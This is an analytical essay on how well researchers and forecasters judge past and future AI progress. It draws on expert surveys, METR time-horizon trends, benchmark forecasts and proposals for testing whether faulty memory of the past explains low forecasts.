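Researchers chose the second half by a wide margin in all three rounds. Either AI progress sped up fairly continuously from about 2010 to 2023, or researchers tend to favour the recent half regardless of the actual pace. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two rounds, but the share choosing the second half rose by only four percentage points. The organisers could measure any such bias by asking the same question of researchers in a field where records show steady progress.

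### Robin Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson got very different answers in an informal poll, which he described on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2012. Whenever he met an experienced AI researcher, he asked what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, and most researchers had noticed no acceleration.

AI Impacts adopted Hanson's approach for its own survey. It asked respondents to think of where their area was when they started, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to match people at the area's tasks. They then estimated what fraction of the whole distance the area had covered. Dividing the years worked by this fraction shows how long the whole journey would take at a constant speed:

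5 years ÷ 0.25 = 20 years

For the typical answers in Hanson's poll, the same calculation gives 200 to 400 years. The median in the 2023 survey was 19 years. Grace and colleagues compare this with forecasts that count from the date of the survey, but their formula counts from when the respondent started work. If the 19 years came straight from the formula, some of those years had already passed by the time of the survey. Either way, the figures from Hanson's poll are more than ten times as long.

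Much of the difference between the two groups' answers could come from the periods they cover. Researchers who answered Hanson in 2012 were looking back to 1992. A deep neural network first won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, at the very end of that period. The typical 2023 respondent had seen only the years after that. Both groups could be right, in which case AI progress sped up between the two periods even though Hanson's researchers had seen no acceleration within theirs.

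The two polls also reached different people. Hanson spoke to a small number of researchers with long careers, some in subfields that later shrank. AI Impacts wrote to thousands of people who had just published at the most competitive venues, where declining subfields have few authors.

The wording could explain some of the disagreement about acceleration. Someone who saw slightly more progress in the second half might pick it in a survey but truthfully tell Hanson that they had noticed no acceleration. Hanson also polled people in conversation, and they may answer an economist they have just met differently than they would an anonymous form.

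AI Impacts could find out how much career length matters by looking only at respondents with 20 or more years in their area. It already reports some of this group's answers about the risks of AI separately.

### What halving an input would have done

The survey also asked respondents to imagine that the past decade had gone differently. They estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected with half as much of some input, such as funding. The median answers were:

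| Change to the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

In 2023, cheaper computing again ranked first, while researcher effort and algorithms ranked last. Algorithms had tied for second a year earlier. The two groups were judging decades that overlapped by about nine years, so the history itself can hardly explain the change. Chance and the wider range of conferences in 2023 are more likely explanations, and in either case small differences in the ranking are weak evidence of what drove AI progress.

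Individual answers varied widely for every input. Grace and colleagues wrote in the January 2024 preprint that the fairly even results across inputs counted against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress. The journal version omits this remark.

For all five inputs, many more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. Respondents had to estimate how much *less* progress there would have been, so anyone who thought the input made no difference should have answered 0%. Someone reading quickly might have answered 100%, meaning that all of the progress would still have happened. But some extreme answers may be sincere, since a researcher who believes that deep learning became practical only because computing got cheap might think there would have been almost no progress otherwise.

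Even a median can shift when some respondents misunderstand the question. Suppose 80 out of 100 people understand it, and their answers are spread evenly from 0% to 80%, with a median of 40%. If the other 20 all answer 100% by mistake, the median for the whole group rises to 50%.

The sample answers in the instructions may also have affected the responses. In 2016, the question about computing costs gave 75 and 20 as example answers, the one about researchers gave 50 and 20, and the other three gave only 20. Anchoring on the 75 could have raised the answers about computing. It can't be the full explanation, because the answers about algorithms had the same median that year with only 20 as an example.

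### Comparing the answers with measurements

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even the lower rate amounts to about a millionfold growth in a decade. A 20-fold fall in the cost of computing explains only a small part of that growth. The rest came mostly from companies spending far more on each model.

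If costs had fallen only fivefold and companies had spent the same amounts, models at the end of the decade would have had a quarter of the computing power they actually had. Since computing power grew about fourfold a year, the field would have been one year behind after ten years, a loss of about 10%. The median answer in 2022 was a loss of 60%.

The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, because the question didn't specify what else would have stayed the same. Companies might have invested much less if early results had cost four times as much, and researchers would have run fewer experiments. But these are guesses about how people would have behaved, which measurements of computing power can't test.

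Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same result. In 2013, Katja Grace, who later led the survey, compared six areas, including chess programs and the factoring of large numbers. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that algorithms and computing power had contributed about equally to progress in image recognition.

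The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere. They examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would make training about 380 times as efficient, and halving every five months about 17 million times.

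With the central figure, algorithms contribute 15 doublings over a decade. Computing power, growing fourfold a year, contributes another 20, so algorithms account for 43% of the total. Half as much algorithmic progress would have removed 7.5 doublings, or 21% of the total. The ends of the interval give reductions of 15% and 27%. All three reductions are well below the survey's median of 50%, but this comparison assumes that doublings are the right unit, and respondents may have had another in mind.

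### Why credit has no single correct division

When inputs multiply each other, the share of progress due to one of them depends on how somebody does the accounting. Suppose computing power grows 100-fold and algorithms become 10 times as efficient, so that a system's output rises from 1 to 1,000. All of these are defensible answers to the question of how much of the gain came from algorithms:

| Way of dividing the gain of 999 | Share due to algorithms |
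|---|---|
| Improve the algorithms first (1 to 10), then add computing power | 1% |
| Add computing power first (1 to 100), then improve the algorithms | 90% |
| Average the two orders | 45% |
| Count factors of ten (one of the three) | 33% |

Epoch AI's researchers have divided credit using the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. This treats all the inputs by the same rule, but it is a convention for dividing the gain and doesn't reveal each input's true share.

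The survey's question has the same problem. In this example, halving algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale means an improvement of about 3.2 times instead of 10, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. Output would then reach 316 instead of 1,000. Respondents who agree on every fact will therefore answer 68% if they think in units of output and 17% if they think in factors of ten.

The survey's medians suggest that few respondents measured progress in factors of ten or in doublings. On such a scale, if inputs contribute separately, the reductions in progress from halving each input in turn should add up to 50%. In 2022, the medians for computing costs, training data and algorithms alone add up to 160%. Respondents may have been thinking of output, or believed that each input is of little use without the others. Some of the inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and computers.

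Recent work suggests that better algorithms don't help by the same factor at every scale, so using logarithms may not solve the problem. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from the period on small models, and together these explained less than a 10-fold gain. According to published results, innovations they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

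They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. By extrapolating this trend to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Much of this result rests on extrapolation, but it would explain why experiments on small models had found so little gain.

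Even on a logarithmic scale, a new design's share of progress can depend on whether it comes before or after growth in computing power. Suppose the design is twice as efficient as the old one in small models and 100 times as efficient in large ones, while computing power grows 10,000-fold. Effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware, rises a millionfold, or by six factors of ten. The design contributes 0.3 of those six (5%) if it comes first, but two (33%) if the computing power comes first.

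Researchers who work at different scales could then give different but correct accounts of past progress. A university group that trains small models may have seen modest gains from algorithms in the same years that a large company saw enormous ones. The survey probably underrepresents the companies, because people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents in 2023 as among those who didn't reply.

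### Which answers someone could check

How long a respondent has worked in an area is the easiest answer to check, because a list of publications would usually show it. Whether progress in the area sped up is harder to check, but it is often possible. AI Impacts asks respondents to name their area, so it could pick a standard test for each area, such as the error rate in speech recognition, and decide in advance whether to count percentage points or proportional improvements. This wouldn't work well for areas defined by a method, such as reinforcement learning, which people apply to many different tasks.

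A respondent's estimate of how far a field has come towards human level can't be checked at the time, because the remaining distance is unknown, but it implies a date for reaching human level that can be checked later. For example, if a researcher said in 2016 that speech recognition had come halfway in the previous six years, it would have reached human level in 2022 at a constant speed. AI has since matched people in enough areas that many of the 2016 answers could be scored this way, although a correct date wouldn't prove that the researcher had judged the distance well.

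The questions about halved inputs are counterfactual, and only two of the five allow even a partial check. A laboratory can train a model with older algorithms, or with half the data, and measure how much worse it performs. This shows the effect on one model at one scale, but not what researchers would have done over a decade with poorer tools. No laboratory can rerun the decade with half the researchers, half the funding or more expensive computers.

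A narrower question would be easier to score. The organisers could ask how many times as much computing power a 2017 model design needs to match a particular recent model on a particular test, and run the experiment before publishing the survey. The answers would show whether researchers know how much algorithms have improved at that scale, but not how much of AI's progress the algorithms caused.

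## How errors about the past and present affect AI forecasts

A simple forecast depends on where things stand now and how fast they have been changing. A mistake about either will carry over into the predicted date. Forecasters can also fail to use what they know about how similar forecasts turned out.

### A wrong start, a wrong rate and an unused record

METR's time horizons are a convenient example because they have grown roughly exponentially. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will manage software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the horizon is now S hours and doubles every D months, then

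months to wait = D × log₂(160/S).

| What the forecaster believes | Doublings needed | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour now, doubling every 7 months | 7.3 | 51 |
| 2 hours now, doubling every 7 months | 6.3 | 44 |
| 1 hour now, doubling every 4 months | 7.3 | 29 |
| 2 hours now, doubling every 4 months | 6.3 | 25 |

If the bottom row is true, a forecast based on the top row will be off by 26 months. Most of that error comes from the doubling time. Correcting only the doubling time reduces the error by 22 months, while correcting only the starting point reduces it by 7.

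Which error matters more depends on how far away the target is. Starting from 1 hour instead of 2 adds one doubling to the forecast whatever the target, but an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling. For a target of only 4 hours, correcting the starting point would shorten the forecast by 7 months, and correcting the doubling time would shorten it by 6. Forecasting models that use staff reports of their own speed-up can also contain errors in the rate of progress.

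Seymour Fox left a record unused when he wrote down a short forecast despite knowing how long other curriculum teams had taken. Suppose the forecaster in the top row has made several earlier predictions about time horizons, and they typically came true in 70% of the time allowed. Multiplying 51 months by 0.7 gives about 36 months, which is still too long but much closer, and the forecaster didn't have to find out which of the two facts was wrong. This correction only works if the errors keep going in the same direction.

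### Starting points that go out of date

Forecasters who remember past results correctly can still start from an outdated baseline, because new models can beat the published scores within weeks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, as well as from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP asked in late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems.

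The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models may score lower on a harder set. The forecast will still be too low, because the question asks for the best score, and the institute says the answer will now be at least 33%. But the jump was smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the article pointed out. When LEAP asked its question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total. An expert who started from one problem in 15 (7%) and predicted 14% was expecting the best model to solve one more problem.

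The Expert Survey on Progress in AI raises a more basic doubt, which is whether researchers know what AI can already do. In 2023 it asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could build a system for the task within a year. The organisers kept all the tasks from 2016, even any that they thought AI had already achieved. Grace and colleagues don't say which these were, but there are some obvious candidates:

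- writing readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list
- writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism check
- playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

GPT-4 had been available for seven months and could write quicksort. It could probably write the essay too. Poker is more debatable, because a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019 but had not entered a tournament. All three tasks were among the 33 that respondents collectively gave at least an even chance of becoming feasible by 2033, but the right answer for any task that AI could already do was 2023.

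Respondents who gave a later date for a task may have known that it had already been done, because the question's format made that hard to say. Half the respondents had to give the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who thought it was already feasible could only answer 100% for all three, the same answer as someone who was certain it would take nine years.

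Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks carried over from 2016 had later predicted dates in the newer survey rounds. A later date can be reasonable, since a task that people had expected AI to do by 2020 but that it still couldn't do in 2023 needed a new date. The survey would be more informative if respondents first said whether AI could already do the task.

### A faster rate that forecasters knew about

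In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised the prediction to more than 100 hours and explained the original one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on Planned Obsolescence.

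The prediction had started from the 5-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and a remembered rule of thumb, two doublings a year. Cotra found two faults in it. The 5 hours belonged to 24 November 2025, when the model came out, and not to the start of January. Horizons had also been doubling faster than the rule of thumb implied. In this table, the middle column gives Cotra's own calculations for the end of 2026, and the right-hand column repeats them with the corrected date:

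| Doubling time | 5 hours at the start of January | 5 hours on 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (average for 2019 to 2025) | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| About 4 months (since 2024) | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months (2025 alone) | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Correcting the date raises the forecast by between about an eighth and a quarter, while the choice of doubling time more than triples it. Cotra raised the prediction from 20 hours to 24 because of the 4-month doubling time, but mostly ignored the 3.5-month one, which "wasn't salient" beside the rule of thumb. The main error was therefore failing to use a known figure.

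This is one person's account, given afterwards. The 100-hour figure is also a forecast and may turn out too high. Cotra thought METR might struggle to create tasks that measure such long horizons.

LEAP's forecasters may also have relied on the older trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 to a question about a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The survey's baseline was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

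An increase from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, the average pace since 2019. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The survey included a baseline, so forgetting the starting point is unlikely to explain the low forecasts, although the baseline went out of date in 18 days.

### Who was too low and who was too high

Forecasters have not always been too low, even over the same period. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers and newsletter readers to predict the coming year, and 421 people did. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI scored the results, including these:

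| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
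| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, and they were far too low on revenue. Their estimates of public concern were about three times the actual level, much as people overestimate rare causes of death. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

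The survey's revenue baseline of $4.7 billion was too low because it relied on August 2024 figures for OpenAI. By December, the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly half of the proportional gap between the forecast and actual revenue. Epoch AI thinks the old figure mattered less than this suggests, because many forecasters mentioned growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct baseline. In either case, much of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and few people could have expected that from the past.

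The benchmark scores in the survey also changed while it was running, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the o3 results and 275 who answered after. Comparing the two groups could show how much an updated starting point changes a forecast, but only roughly, because people chose when to answer and some early respondents may have heard about o3 anyway.

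Other groups underestimated progress more consistently. The Forecasting Research Institute found in September 2025 that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

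In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. He belongs to LEAP and was more optimistic than most of its members, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's forecasters had predicted the 40% almost exactly with at least six months' less data than Todd, so knowing more recent history evidently doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

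The largest miss concerned mathematics. In 2023, respondents to the survey of AI authors gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In the next round, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for the same milestone was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd says AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI reaching the survey's milestone by December 2027 at 7%, partly because a model might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack original ideas. That was a mistake about what the scores on such problems meant, so more accurate scores would not have corrected it.

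Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment, but some overestimated progress in AI itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

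These results provide much less evidence than dozens of independent tests would, because one year of unexpectedly fast progress makes forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and some outcomes are uncertain. For example, Todd gives a best score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33%. Both are above the forecast of 14%, so the forecast was too low, but it's unclear by how much.

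### The same milestone, decades apart

For distant milestones, wording can move a forecast by far more than the 26 months in the worked example. The 2023 survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A random half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues calculated that the chance would reach 50% in 17 years based on the first group's answers, and in 34 years based on the second group's.

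Analysts had to fit curves to people's answers to get these two figures, but the curves did not create the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. The medians were:

| Milestone | People who gave years | People who gave chances |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
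| Machines can do every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

The table also shows that people expected machines to take over every occupation much later than every task. With both kinds of answer combined, the date by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This gap of about 70 years is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do all of them should be able to do the job.

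Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered examples such as surgeon and lorry driver, and may have thought more about physical work. They may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the survey told them to consider only whether machines could do the work. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, and the combined forecast reached an even chance in 2073, a different year from the result of either question alone.

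Reports of a forecast can leave out a condition in the question. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts for the chance that, before 2100, more than half its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), but a report that left out the condition could easily give the chance as 50%. Respondents were also predicting what their colleagues would say, which researchers often get wrong.

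After criticism in an online forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised a report that had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that events most resemble the rapid scenario.

Respondents' answers differ by a factor of two depending on whether a survey asks for years or chances. The difference should be small if they worked out their dates from a starting point and a rate, so many probably turned a general impression into a number. Correcting their beliefs about past progress might then change their long-range forecasts much less than the worked example suggests.

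### Testing whether faulty memory is the cause

Low forecasts are weak evidence that people misremember the past, because someone who remembers it perfectly can make them too. Suppose a forecaster knows that the time horizon is 2 hours and was 1 hour four months ago, but wrongly assumes that it will grow by another hour every four months. They would expect it to take 53 years to reach 160 hours, when it would take only 25 months if the time horizon kept doubling.

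Caution has a milder effect. A forecaster who knows about both the 7-month and the 4-month trends, and compromises on 5.5 months, will predict a wait of 35 months. Todd admits that many of Todd's early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster one would last. Todd also admits to not having fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Compromising between trends was a reasonable choice that turned out badly, so it would be unfair to count it as a mistake about the past.

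People can also misjudge what companies will do. Some forecasters expected AI developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. When customers or investors spend far more than before, as they did in 2025, even a forecast based on accurate records will be too low.

None of these scored forecasts lets us separate faulty recall from the other causes of error. Cotra's account comes closest, but it is one person's reconstruction. In the experiments, learning how long an earlier task had taken made people's predictions more accurate, but those tasks were short and unrelated to AI.

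A randomised survey could test the idea directly. All respondents would first estimate some recent facts from memory, such as the longest time horizon today and a year ago. A random half would then see the true figures, and everyone would forecast the horizon a year ahead. Everyone would make the initial estimates because thinking about the past might itself improve forecasts, so the two halves would differ only in whether they had seen the true figures.

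Suppose forecasters who saw no past data predict 20 hours, those who saw the data predict 30, and the true figure a year later is 45. Seeing the data would have raised the forecast by a factor of 1.5, but the forecast would have had to rise by another factor of 1.5 to be correct. Faulty knowledge of the past would therefore explain half of the error in proportional terms, and caution, bad extrapolation or unexpected events would explain the rest. If faulty memory is the cause, the data should also make the most difference to people whose estimates of the past were least accurate.

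If individual forecasts typically vary by a factor of three, the test would usually detect a 20% difference with about 500 people in each half. The survey of AI authors is big enough for this, but the question would have to go to far more people than the roughly 250 who usually see each task. Some respondents might look up the figures before answering, which would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect.

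Organisers could also recontact earlier respondents, ask them to recall what AI could do when they last answered, and check the replies against the scores published at the time. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted researchers from the 2016 round, and 264 of LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered both its first and its eighth survey.

If seeing the true figures didn't change respondents' forecasts, their estimates from memory would help to show why. Accurate estimates would mean that respondents already knew the facts and that the error in their forecasts came from something else. If the estimates were badly wrong, respondents saw the correct figures but didn't use them.
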